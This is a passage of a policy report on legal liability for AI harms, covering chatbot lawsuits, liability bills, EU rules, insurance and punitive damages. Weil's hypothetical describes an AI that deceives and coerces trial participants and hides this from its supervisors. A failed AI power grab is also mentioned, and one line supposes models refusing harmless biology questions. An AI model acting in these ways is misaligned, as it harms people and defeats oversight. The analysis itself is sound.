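Product liability is less strict than it sounds. For a faulty design, many courts ask whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer alternative, which is close to asking whether it was negligent. The maker must also allow for foreseeable misuse, so the user's bad intentions don't automatically defeat the claim. Courts haven't settled whether product liability applies to AI at all. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out that courts have typically treated software as a service. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that the contents of a mushroom guide were not a product, after two readers who relied on it needed liver transplants.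 But in May 2025, in a suit over a teenager's suicide, a Florida federal judge let product claims proceed against the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. A missing safeguard could be a defect in the app, but the harmful answer itself looks more like the contents of the mushroom guide.

Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities would help the families most, because they would not have to show that a better filter existed. It can apply even when someone else causes the harm deliberately. In a 1978 case from Alaska, thieves blew up an explosives store near Anchorage to hide what they had taken. The state's supreme court still held the storage company liable, because the risk of a deliberate explosion was part of what made storing explosives so dangerous. The case would be a useful precedent for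 the families if thieves stole a developer's weights and used them in an attack. Strict liability is harder to apply to the ordinary sale of a model. Courts have generally refused to treat making or selling guns as abnormally dangerous, since the harm comes from how buyers use them, and a developer would make the same argument about its customers.

### If the user altered the weights

When the user downloads the weights and trains the model to stop refusing, the families lose several of these arguments. There may be no application firm to sue. The model that helped him was also an altered version of the one the developer published, and product law often protects a maker when someone else has substantially changed its product.

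New York's highest court decided a similar question about a factory machine in 1980. A customer had cut a hole in the machine's safety gate, and a young worker was injured. The court held that the manufacturer was not liable for defective design, even though it knew that the customer did this. In 1998 the same court said that a manufacturer might still have to warn people about the danger of removing a guard. Such a warning could protect a worker, but it would not protect travellers in a railway station from an attacker, who would ignore it.

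Other states are more willing to hold a maker responsible for alterations it could foresee, and a publisher of open weights can easily foresee that someone will remove the safeguards. The families could also sue for negligence, arguing that it was careless to publish a model with that capability at all because its safeguards were so easy to remove. On that argument, removing them would not break the chain of causation, because the risk of removal is part of what made publication careless. This is a bold claim, because a court would have to find that nobody should have released the model. The publisher would reply that the release had large benefits and that other open models offered similar help. If a third person had removed the safeguards and posted the altered model, that person would be an easier target than the original publisher, provided the families could find them.

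### The shield for gun makers

Gun makers face the same question about their customers' crimes, and a federal statute now shields them from most of this liability. They often won such lawsuits even before the statute. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers owed people shot with illegally obtained handguns no duty of care in how they marketed their guns, partly because so many parties stood between the manufacturer and the shooter.

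The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 goes further. It bars most civil suits against makers and sellers of guns over harm from criminal misuse by others. The main exceptions cover:

- a seller who supplies a gun to someone it should know is likely to misuse it, or whose breach of a safety statute counts as negligence;
- a maker or seller who knowingly breaks a law on the sale or marketing of guns, if this is a proximate cause of the harm;
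- a person convicted of transferring a gun knowing that someone would use it in a serious crime;
- breach of contract or warranty;
- injuries from a defect in a gun during its intended or reasonably foreseeable use.

The last exception does not apply if someone fired the gun in a deliberate criminal act, because the statute makes that act the "sole proximate cause" of the harm. Under a rule like this, the families in the hypothetical case could not win a design claim, even if the developer could easily have added a better filter.

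Plaintiffs can still recover large sums through the exceptions. Families of victims of the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting sued the rifle maker Remington over its advertising, and in 2019 Connecticut's supreme court allowed that claim to proceed under a state law on unfair trade practices. The families settled for $73 million in 2022, which Remington's insurers paid. Mexico also sued gun makers, accusing them of helping dealers who supplied Mexican cartels. In 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously held that the shield barred the suit, because Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the makers had aided and abetted illegal sales.

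AI developers have no equivalent statute. The closest is Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what other people post, but it probably does not cover a chatbot's answers, because the chatbot writes them itself. The developer in the hypothetical case would therefore have to contest duty and causation under ordinary tort law. If Congress copied the gun statute for AI developers, including its exception for knowing violations, knowingly breaking an AI safety law could become one of the few ways for a developer to lose its protection.

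### What courts have decided so far

Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, counted 30 new suits over Tumbler Ridge alone. In the cases about violence to others, courts have ruled on procedure, evidence and temporary protection, but not on whether a developer is liable for a user's violence.

OpenAI has asked a federal judge in California to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge cases. The company also argues that British Columbia is the right place for a trial, Weichel reports. In December the judge ordered the release of the shooter's chats with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). The release gives the public more evidence on breach and causation, but the motion to dismiss was still pending when the company's arguments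 became public a few days later.

After Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself, her estate sued OpenAI in a California state court, alleging that ChatGPT had accepted and built up his delusions, Courthouse News reports. In April 2026 a judge refused to dismiss or pause a parallel federal suit, finding only that the two cases differed enough for both to continue, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). That same month a California state judge temporarily ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Such an order can protect a known person from a known user, but it does little to stop an unidentified attacker.

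A widow's suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is closer to the hypothetical case, because she says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI argues that it could not have known his plan and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It has also raised a First Amendment defense, which the widow disputes in Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The First Amendment did not protect the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, when relatives of three murder victims sued in the 1990s. But that publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals, and AI developers are unlikely to concede anything similar.

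### Proposals in Congress

At a hearing on 30 September 2026, senators from both parties pressed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy, addresses hacking by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that the two senators had introduced the bill, but a day later LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, described it as still planned.

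*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) gives the fullest account of the bill's terms. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that the agent was able to hack. Developers could therefore be liable if a criminal got past weak safeguards to attack a hospital's computers, but they would not be liable under this test for the toxin in the railway station.

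Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that laws written for human offenders often require proof of intent, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). This makes it difficult to hold developers criminally liable. A test of what the developer "should have known" partly avoids the problem, but it also makes carelessness a crime. Ohm recommended strict liability for serious injuries and deaths linked to AI cyberattacks, and a right for victims to sue under the hacking law, LaCasse reports.

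A week later Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Trahan's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, presents it as a response to harm caused by developers' agents. That description clearly fits an agent that goes wrong by itself, but a user's deliberate attack is a different case. The families would gain much less from the draft if it left the ordinary rules on intervening crimes in place.

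*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office, explains that the AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products. That would settle the argument about whether a model is a product, but the families would still have to prove a defect and show that it caused the deaths. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were also working in September on a general duty of care for AI firms and a power to block unsafe models.

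### Europe's new product rules

The European Union has settled much of what American courts are still deciding. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, once member states have written it into national law. An injured person must prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but need not prove carelessness. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

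Under the directive, if a defect and a third party's act together cause damage, the third party's role does not reduce the company's liability to the victim. In the railway station case, the developer could therefore not reduce the compensation it owed by pointing to the killer's larger share of the blame. The families would still have to prove that the model was less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and that this helped cause the deaths. A developer could reply that no safeguard stops every determined attacker. It could also argue that the harm came from information, which the directive's preamble says is not a product.

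The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes an open-weight model may not be liable. A company that builds those weights into a commercial product can be liable for defects in them. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and supplies it to others counts as its manufacturer. This rule could apply to a business that sells a model with the safeguards removed, but not to an attacker who alters a copy for his own use.

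A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims who sue over fault. The European Commission's 2022 proposal would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it withdrew it later that year. Negligence claims against developers therefore still depend on each member state's national law, including its rules on when another person's crime breaks the chain of causation.

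## Liability for harm too large for anyone to pay

A court can order a developer to pay for a catastrophe, but victims cannot collect more than the developer has. Anthropic, one of the richest developers, had $131 billion on hand when it filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If somebody used its model to do $1 trillion of harm and a court held the company fully liable, that money would fall $869 billion short.

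At this scale even the richest developers are judgment-proof. Suppose a model carries a 0.2 percent chance of such an attack, and a $500 million safeguard would remove the risk. The safeguard would prevent $2 billion of expected harm but save the company only $262 million in expected damages (0.2 percent of $131 billion), so the threat of damages alone does not justify buying it.

Insurance would run out long before it covered the largest harms. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil estimated that policies top out at around $10 billion. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so a policy of that size would cover about 1,000 deaths. An epidemic could do over a thousand times more harm. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16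 trillion.

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes where compensation would not be feasible. Nobody has measured this, but if he is right, ordinary damages give developers a reason to prevent only the smaller part of the harm.

### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes charging developers for a catastrophe before it happens. Courts would do this through punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation, usually to punish outrageous conduct. Weil would apply them to near misses, where an AI system does harm that its developer can pay for but could easily have done far more.

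In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its human supervisors. The drug causes $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe averaging $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, which is divided among the participants as punitive damages of $20 million each.

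The participants keep this money, so none of it is reserved for the victims of a later catastrophe. The award is meant to make the developer take the $2 billion into account when it decides whether to release the system. A developer that expects such an award might delay the release or fix the system, and so never have to pay.

These figures give the right incentive only if a near miss is almost certain to happen and lead to a lawsuit. If the chance of that is 10 percent, the developer expects to pay a tenth of the award, so the award must be ten times larger to have the same effect.

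| Chance of a near miss that leads to a lawsuit | Punitive award needed | Award per plaintiff | Ratio to ordinary damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100 percent** | $2 billion | $20 million | 200 to 1 |
| **10 percent** | $20 billion | $200 million | 2,000 to 1 |
| **1 percent** | $200 billion | $2 billion | 20,000 to 1 |

The award in the last row is more than Anthropic had on hand, so the remedy is limited by the same inability to pay that it was meant to address.

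Even the 200 to 1 ratio would be hard to defend in an American court. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court threw out $145 million in punitive damages on a $1 million loss and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process. At 9 to 1, the participants in the drug trial could receive $90 million in punitive damages, or 4.5 percent of the $2 billion. Courts also require proof of malice or recklessness, which Weil accepts that plaintiffs could rarely provide in an AI case.

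Weil adds in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that no precedent exists for basing punitive damages on harm that never happened. The closest is probably *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a $19,000 loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court explained that potential harm counts only if the plaintiff might have suffered it, and barred juries from punishing a defendant for injuries to people outside the lawsuit. Nearly everyone who would die in Weil's catastrophe has no connection to the drug trial, so these limits appear to exclude their deaths from the damages.

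Weil expects reform to come from legislatures more than from courts. A statute could drop the malice requirement, and he suggests it might also ease the due process problem by giving companies fair notice. A statute could not repeal the rule about strangers, because that rule comes from the Constitution. A fine or fee paid to the state would avoid the rule more easily than damages paid to a plaintiff.

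The 0.2 percent figure is also a guess. If the true figure were 0.02 percent, the right award would be $200 million, and the two sides' experts could easily disagree by more than a factor of ten. Weil replies that any policy against catastrophe depends on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. He also thinks random errors do little damage so long as juries don't consistently err in one direction. Developers would then face roughly the right penalty on average, although a single wrong verdict could ruin one of them.

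### Warnings before an attack

Weil says his scheme works only if developers expect smaller incidents to occur before a catastrophe, and if the cheapest ways of preventing those incidents also reduce the risk of catastrophe. He sees no strong reason to think that either condition fails. But he concedes in *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) that if smaller incidents are unlikely to come first, developers would have too little incentive to prevent catastrophes.

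His examples involve AI systems that pursue the wrong goal, such as the drug trial or a system that tries to seize power and fails. There are sometimes warnings before deliberate attacks too. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed eight people with nerve gas in Matsumoto in 1994, nine months before its attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14. If a developer had helped the cult make the gas, the Matsumoto victims would have had a claim against the developer.

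Other warnings produce no lawsuit. In 1993 the same cult sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo, but the strain was harmless and nobody fell ill, so nobody would have had a claim, however close the cult had come to mass murder. The same is true when police arrest a plotter in time. If an attack used a contagious disease, an outbreak that did not die out early might also become an epidemic before any court heard a case.

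Whether the second condition holds depends on the kind of misuse. A developer can reduce lawsuits over threats and shootings by closing the accounts of people who write about violence, but this does little to stop a careful person from asking about biological viruses. Safeguards against hacking are more likely to prevent both small and large harms, because a criminal who extorts money from a small firm and an attacker who shuts down a power grid may need similar help.

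Weil anticipates that developers might eliminate small incidents without reducing the large risk. He would therefore award punitive damages only to the extent that preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. This keeps the penalty accurate, but courts would award almost no punitive damages for the risk of a biological attack in the most common misuse cases. The scheme looks useful against large cyberattacks but weak against engineered epidemics, where the potential harm is greatest.

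A near miss by an attacker is also harder to interpret than a malfunction. The attacker may have failed because the model gave poor advice, or because he could not obtain the materials. The chance of a later catastrophe depends on how many people want to cause one, which a jury cannot learn by studying the model.

### Insurance as a condition of release

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for models that have more dangerous capabilities. A company could deploy a model only if an insurer would cover it at an affordable price or investors would put up enough capital instead. This would make insurers and investors private upstream gatekeepers, but Weil still regards liability as the main mechanism because it is what the insurer would have to pay for.

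The advantage of compulsory insurance is that the developer pays for the risk immediately, through its premium, even if its managers think a disaster will never happen. But the premium reflects only the harm that the policy covers. If the risk of a catastrophe were 0.2 percent, a policy at Trout's commercial limit of $20 billion, twice Weil's estimate, would cost about $40 million plus the insurer's expenses and profit. The expected harm from a $1 trillion catastrophe would be $2 billion, so the developer would pay for only 2 percent of it. Compulsory insurance would therefore improve the incentives of a start-up that could not pay $20 billion more than those of a giant that could.

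Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else will pay for the harm. Economists call this moral hazard. According to Trout, insurers can counter it by charging risky customers more, making customers pay part of each loss, inspecting them, and refusing to cover those who ignore safety standards. Some insurers also fund safety research. Others have charged too little in order to win customers, or have encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information.

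To use these methods against misuse, an insurer would have to know what help a model could give an attacker, how often its safeguards fail when people try to defeat them, and how well the developer guards the weights. It would need to check again after each release. Some of the evidence would come from records of what users did, so insurers might press developers to keep more of these records, though summary figures could often be enough.

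Insurers can see much less than this today. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, applies nine standard criteria for whether a risk is insurable. Generative AI clearly fails three of them: the largest possible loss, the frequency of losses and the insurer's knowledge of its customers. Insurers often don't know which models a business customer uses, or whether the controls it describes exist.

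Insurance has improved safety where insurers had many losses to study and could inspect what they covered. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and American states and cities have written its model codes into law. Car insurers paid for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash tests have influenced car design for decades. Private insurance for underground fuel tanks also appears to have reduced leaks. Cyber insurance has a more mixed record. CSIS credits its underwriters with setting much of corporate security practice, but also finds that the market took about 20 years to mature and that insurers never developed a good way to verify what customers told them. Without that verification, insurers could price the risk without doing much to reduce it.

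Catastrophic misuse of AI has more in common with cyberattacks than with house fires. Trout is nevertheless optimistic about insuring AI catastrophes in general, because companies tend to neglect rare disasters and regulators force insurers to plan for them. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a year's reasonably foreseeable losses with 99.5 percent confidence. That is a demanding test for storms, but it allows an insurer to fail about once in 200 years, so an insurer could pass it without enough capital to cover a catastrophe expected about once in 500 years.

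Trout warns against a broad insurance mandate that companies could satisfy with shallow cover, and favours a narrow one for the catastrophic risks of a few major developers. Ideally, a single specialist insurer would cover them all as a mutual, owned jointly by the developers, so that none could switch to a competitor that scrutinised them less. Trout would also ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they insure, because they leave the risk with that company.

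His argument is strongest for accidents. Attackers pose a harder problem because they look for weaknesses the insurer missed. Many US insurers stopped covering terrorism after the September 2001 attacks, and in 2002 Congress created a federal programme to share the losses. Trout notes that the programme does not try to charge according to risk, and cites evidence that it has made insurers less careful than similar programmes abroad have.

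### What insurers cover now

Most insurers are moving away from AI. CSIS found that more than 60 property and casualty insurers had asked American states in 2026 to let them exclude AI from their policies. It cites a report that regulators had quietly approved over 80 percent of such requests. A few specialist insurers now sell policies that explicitly cover AI, but usually for no more than $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of insurance, which is 1.5 percent of Trout's commercial maximum.

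Existing insurance policies would probably not cover a catastrophic attack. Trout considers it all but certain that they exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Anthropic has warned investors in its listing documents that insurers may lack the capacity to cover harm on that scale, according to Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. It also disclosed there that insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. If Congress required developers to carry $20 billion of cover now, they might not find anyone to sell it.

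Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability can leave potential victims worse off if it raises the cost of insuring them by more than the extra safety is worth. This objection is most persuasive for everyday injuries to a product's own users, who pay for the insurance through higher prices. It is less persuasive for bystanders in a railway station, who pay nothing for the model and have no say in its release.

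The state could insure risks that private companies cannot. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government require AI developers to take out state cover and charge each a fee based on its risk. Because insurers would have no past catastrophes to learn from, officials would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including people at the developers. They would reward honest answers using a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own view and predict what others will answer, and views score higher if they turn out to be more common than the group predicted.

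For a 0.2 percent annual risk of $1 trillion in harm, the fee would be about $2 billion a year. The developer would owe it even if no near miss occurred and nobody could trace an attack to its model. Of the proposals that put a price on catastrophe, this one is the best suited to deliberate misuse. But it is a tax on risk rather than liability for harm, and the size of the fee depends on the survey's estimate of that risk. Developers know the most about their own models, but they also have the most money to save from a low estimate.

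### The nuclear precedent

The United States has had a law for uninsurable accidents since 1957. Private insurers would not cover the full damage from a reactor accident, and power companies would not build reactors without protection. The Price-Anderson Act required operators to buy as much insurance as they could, promised government money above that, and limited their total liability. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with payments from the industry. Cover for an accident at a large commercial reactor now has these layers:

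| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| **Private insurance** | The operator's insurer | $500 million per site |
| **Shared payments** | All operators of large reactors, after an accident | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or roughly $15 billion in total |
| **Harm above the cap** | Nobody automatically, but Congress has promised to consider further compensation | No fixed amount |

Including a surcharge for legal costs, the cap is about $16 billion. Operators pay the shared layer in instalments of roughly $25 million a year per reactor, so collecting it in full would take more than six years. The cap is low compared with the cost of a severe accident. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at ¥21.5 trillion (then nearly $200 billion), well over half of it for compensation and cleanup outside the plant.

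van der Merwe and colleagues suggest the Act as a possible model for AI, and CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar layered scheme for losses that private insurers cannot absorb. CSIS is mainly worried that businesses will stop adopting AI if they cannot insure it. Weil objects because he is worried about the opposite problem. A cap moves the cost of the worst disasters from the developer to the public, and those are the disasters he most wants developers to fear. In his view the bargain made more sense for nuclear power, since regulators knew how to make reactors safe, whereas nobody knows how to guarantee the safety of highly capable AI.

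Trout's account of the Act supports both sides. Private companies accepted more financial responsibility than they otherwise would have because the government promised to help. But the government charged flat fees for its share of the coverage, so safer operators paid no less, and it eventually withdrew that share, partly because companies might rely on a rescue.

A nuclear-style cap of $16 billion would sharply reduce how much a developer as large as Anthropic could lose, since the company's $131 billion is about eight times that amount. Requiring developers to carry at least $16 billion of insurance would instead make a start-up face more of the risk, while leaving a rich company liable for harm above that amount. The Act's compulsory insurance is therefore the part worth copying, if anyone is willing to sell it.

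The Act is also weak evidence of what liability can do by itself, because nuclear operators need a federal licence and the government controls who may hold the fuel. The Act's liability scheme, though generous, excludes claims arising from an act of war, so it leaves out some deliberate attacks.

### Making the industry pay together

Friedman proposes that when one developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for it, the other frontier developers should cover the rest. The proposal is modeled on guaranty funds, through which American insurers pay the claims of a failed competitor. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from measures such as its computing power use, model size and AI revenue.

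Suppose there are five developers with $100 billion each, and one has a 0.2 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. Victims could collect at most $100 billion under ordinary liability and $500 billion under Friedman's plan. Half the harm would still be uncompensated, as would about 97 percent of the harm from an epidemic on the scale of the coronavirus. Weil similarly expects that holding several defendants jointly liable would increase the largest payable sum less than tenfold.

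The developer that caused the harm still loses only its own $100 billion, so its direct incentive does not change. The extra pressure must come from its competitors. Each of the other four now expects to lose $200 million because of this one company's risk, so each has a reason to demand better safeguards or help pay for them. Friedman expects the companies to share safety tools, agree on common practices and perhaps form a mutual insurer. He would exempt this cooperation from antitrust law, which agreements between competitors on how to run their businesses might otherwise violate.

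Moral hazard is a smaller problem than it first appears if competitors pay only after the responsible company has spent everything it has, because that company then gains nothing from their help. However, Friedman worries that bankruptcy could pass valuable staff and technology to a less careful owner, so he also considers having competitors start paying earlier, such as once a fixed sum is reached. The responsible company might then have to repay them over time.

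A more serious flaw in the formula for dividing the bill is that it doesn't reward safeguards. Computing power, model size and revenue measure a developer's size, and none of them falls when a developer adds a better filter against weapons requests, so a careful company would owe as much as a careless one of the same size. To reward safeguards, the formula would have to include the results of safety tests, which brings back the problem of what outsiders can observe.

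For deliberate misuse, the plan has one advantage over ordinary liability, because a developer that had to share the cost of its competitors' liability would have a reason to warn them about an attacker it had turned away, or to help them fix the same weakness. It would also have a reason to share the names of suspicious users, which could greatly expand user surveillance. The plan could do little about an attacker who downloaded an open-weight model from a developer outside it, particularly a developer with no assets in the United States.

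Friedman accepts that shared liability has little effect if courts rarely hold developers liable. If the families in the railway station case could not prove that better safeguards would have stopped the killer, the other developers would owe them nothing either.

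## Whether tort law has reduced harm in practice

Economic theory predicts that people who must pay for the accidents they cause will take more care. Researchers usually test this by checking whether injuries rose after a legislature weakened liability. Many American states have done so, by capping the damages that juries can award or by requiring insurers to pay crash victims no matter who was at fault.

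The widest survey of the results is *Does Tort Deter?* (van Rooij and Brownlee, 2021), a chapter of the *Cambridge Handbook of Compliance* that draws together earlier reviews. It found no conclusive evidence either that tort law deters harm or that it fails to, except in the liability of company directors to their shareholders.

### Doctors, drivers and directors

Medical malpractice has attracted the most research. The most recent review van Rooij and Brownlee use covers 37 studies. Most of the studies that examined quality of care found no change when states capped damages, and the few that found a change mostly contradict the theory that liability reduces harm. In one, for example, patients with bladder cancer were 13 percent less likely to die where states had capped total damages.

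Even a single study's result can be unclear. According to van Rooij and Brownlee, a 2008 study of births by Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod found that caps on damages reduced preventable complications of labour by 6 percent. But Healthcare Economist's *Tort reform and birth outcomes* (2008) quotes Currie and MacLeod as writing that caps increased complications in some versions of their analysis. They also found fewer complications in states that had limited victims' right to collect the whole award from any one defendant. That reform may have made doctors more careful, since a rich hospital no longer had to pay a careless doctor's share.

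Medicine is a weak test of whether liability reduces harm, because only 2 to 3 percent of patients injured by negligence file a claim, and about half of those who do receive money. A doctor who negligently injures a patient therefore has roughly a 1 percent chance of having to pay, and insurance usually covers the bill. Even if damages prevent little harm in medicine, they might prevent a lot in an industry where most victims sue and win.

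Liability has drawbacks too. The review of 37 studies linked caps on damages to lower health spending, more doctors and less defensive medicine, meaning tests and procedures that doctors order mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Other reviews found mixed evidence on whether caps increase the number of doctors. An AI developer that feared lawsuits might similarly make its models refuse harmless questions about biology.

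Studies of drivers are split on whether the threat of lawsuits reduces fatal accidents. Under no-fault insurance, victims claim from an insurer instead of suing, so careless drivers have less to fear. Six studies found that fatal accidents rose by between 2 and 15 percent after a switch to no-fault, and five found no effect. Differences between the laws may explain part of the disagreement. *The Efficacy of the Tort System and Its Alternatives* (Dewees and Trebilcock, 1992) notes that nearly all the American schemes kept a large element of fault. Quebec abolished lawsuits over traffic injuries in 1978, and both studies of that change found more deaths, about 100 more a year in one and about 150 in the other.

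The two Quebec studies differ on the cause. One cites less careful driving. The other mainly cites the new scheme's flat premiums, which brought high-risk drivers such as young men back onto the roads, and tighter enforcement of compulsory insurance, which made previously uninsured drivers less careful. If the second explanation is right, the price of insurance mattered more than the right to sue.

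The evidence looks clear only for company directors, and even there it may be less settled than van Rooij and Brownlee suggest. Seven studies found that directors insured against shareholder lawsuits behaved worse. For instance, their companies were more likely to overpay for other firms and to have to correct their published earnings. But companies choose how much of this insurance to buy, and a board that plans risky deals has good reason to buy more. That would produce the same pattern even if insurance changed nobody's behaviour.

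### Comparing liability with regulation

Dewees and Trebilcock also asked how well regulation had worked against the same kinds of accident. Their review is old, and some of it relies on historical accounts without statistical tests, but it is one of the few to compare tort law with regulation.

| | Deterrence from tort law | Record of regulation |
|---|---|---|
| **Car accidents** | Strongest of the five | Notable successes, with some qualifications |
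| **Medical malpractice** | Mixed | Modest |
| **Defective products** | Mixed | Modest |
| **Pollution** | Weakest of the five | Notable successes, some at too high a cost |
| **Workplace injuries** | Weaker than the levies employers pay into workers' compensation | Modest |

Pollution is the most useful comparison for dangerous AI. Victims often cannot tell who polluted their water or whether it made them ill, so Shavell's theory predicts that lawsuits will deter polluters poorly and that regulation will do better. Dewees and Trebilcock found that both predictions held, but their results for products and workplaces suggest that regulation does not always work where liability fails.

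*Reality in the Economic Analysis of Tort Law* (Schwartz, 1994) offers a sensible way to read this mixed evidence. It rejects the strong claim that tort law deters as thoroughly as economic models predict, but accepts the moderate claim that it deters significantly, though considerably less than the models predict. Schwartz thinks economists waste their time fine-tuning liability rules, because the link between a rule and people's behaviour is too loose for small differences to matter. Similarly, the worked examples with two developers show the direction of the incentives but are a poor guide to how much a real company would spend.

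Critics argue that tort law is a weak deterrent because people often don't know the law, have insurance, cause harm through a moment's inattention, or ignore a small chance of a huge bill. Schwartz replies that the strength of each objection depends on the setting. A homeowner may not know that she can be liable for a visitor's fall, but a large manufacturer employs lawyers and often carries much of its own risk. The biggest AI developers are more like the manufacturer. Schwartz also expects large institutions to judge their exposure to lawsuits reasonably well, though that may be optimistic for a company racing its competitors to release a model.

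### Damage caps and hospital injuries

*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) provides the best recent evidence that malpractice law does deter harm. Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped damages for losses such as pain and suffering. Zabinski and Black compared preventable injuries in those states' hospitals, before and after the caps, with injuries in 26 states that did not adopt caps in that period. The comparison states show what would probably have happened without the caps, if nothing else affected the two groups differently.

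The law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom reviewed an early version of the study for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. She reports that preventable injuries rose by 10 to 15 percent in the states with caps. The rise was gradual, so earlier studies of only the first years after a reform could have missed it. Deaths did not visibly increase, which could explain why studies of mortality had found no effect.

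Engstrom finds it somewhat surprising that patients became less safe at all, given how seldom careless doctors pay. One possible explanation is that hospitals became less careful, since many of them pay their own claims instead of buying insurance. Doctors may also be reacting to a risk of liability that they overestimate. Zabinski and Black acknowledge that another change in health care could have caused the rise in injuries. Their measure of injuries also comes from billing records, which miss some harm. Even so, the study makes it harder to conclude from the older reviews that malpractice law has no effect.

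### Pricing the risk of a leak

Some of the strongest evidence concerns insurance that covers liability. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) studied leaks from underground fuel tanks, most of them at petrol stations. In the late 1980s, new federal rules required tank owners to show that they could pay to clean up a leak and compensate the neighbours. Many owners were small businesses that could not afford a serious leak, so Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up public funds to cover them. The funds typically charged $100 a year per tank, however old or rusty it was.

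By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund going. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance, which cost more for riskier tanks. One insurer's 2004 prices ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. The insurer also raised an owner's premium by 10 to 20 percent after a leak.

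| | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Michigan (private insurance from 1995)** | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61 percent |
| **Illinois (public fund)** | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46 percent |
| **Indiana (public fund)** | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49 percent |

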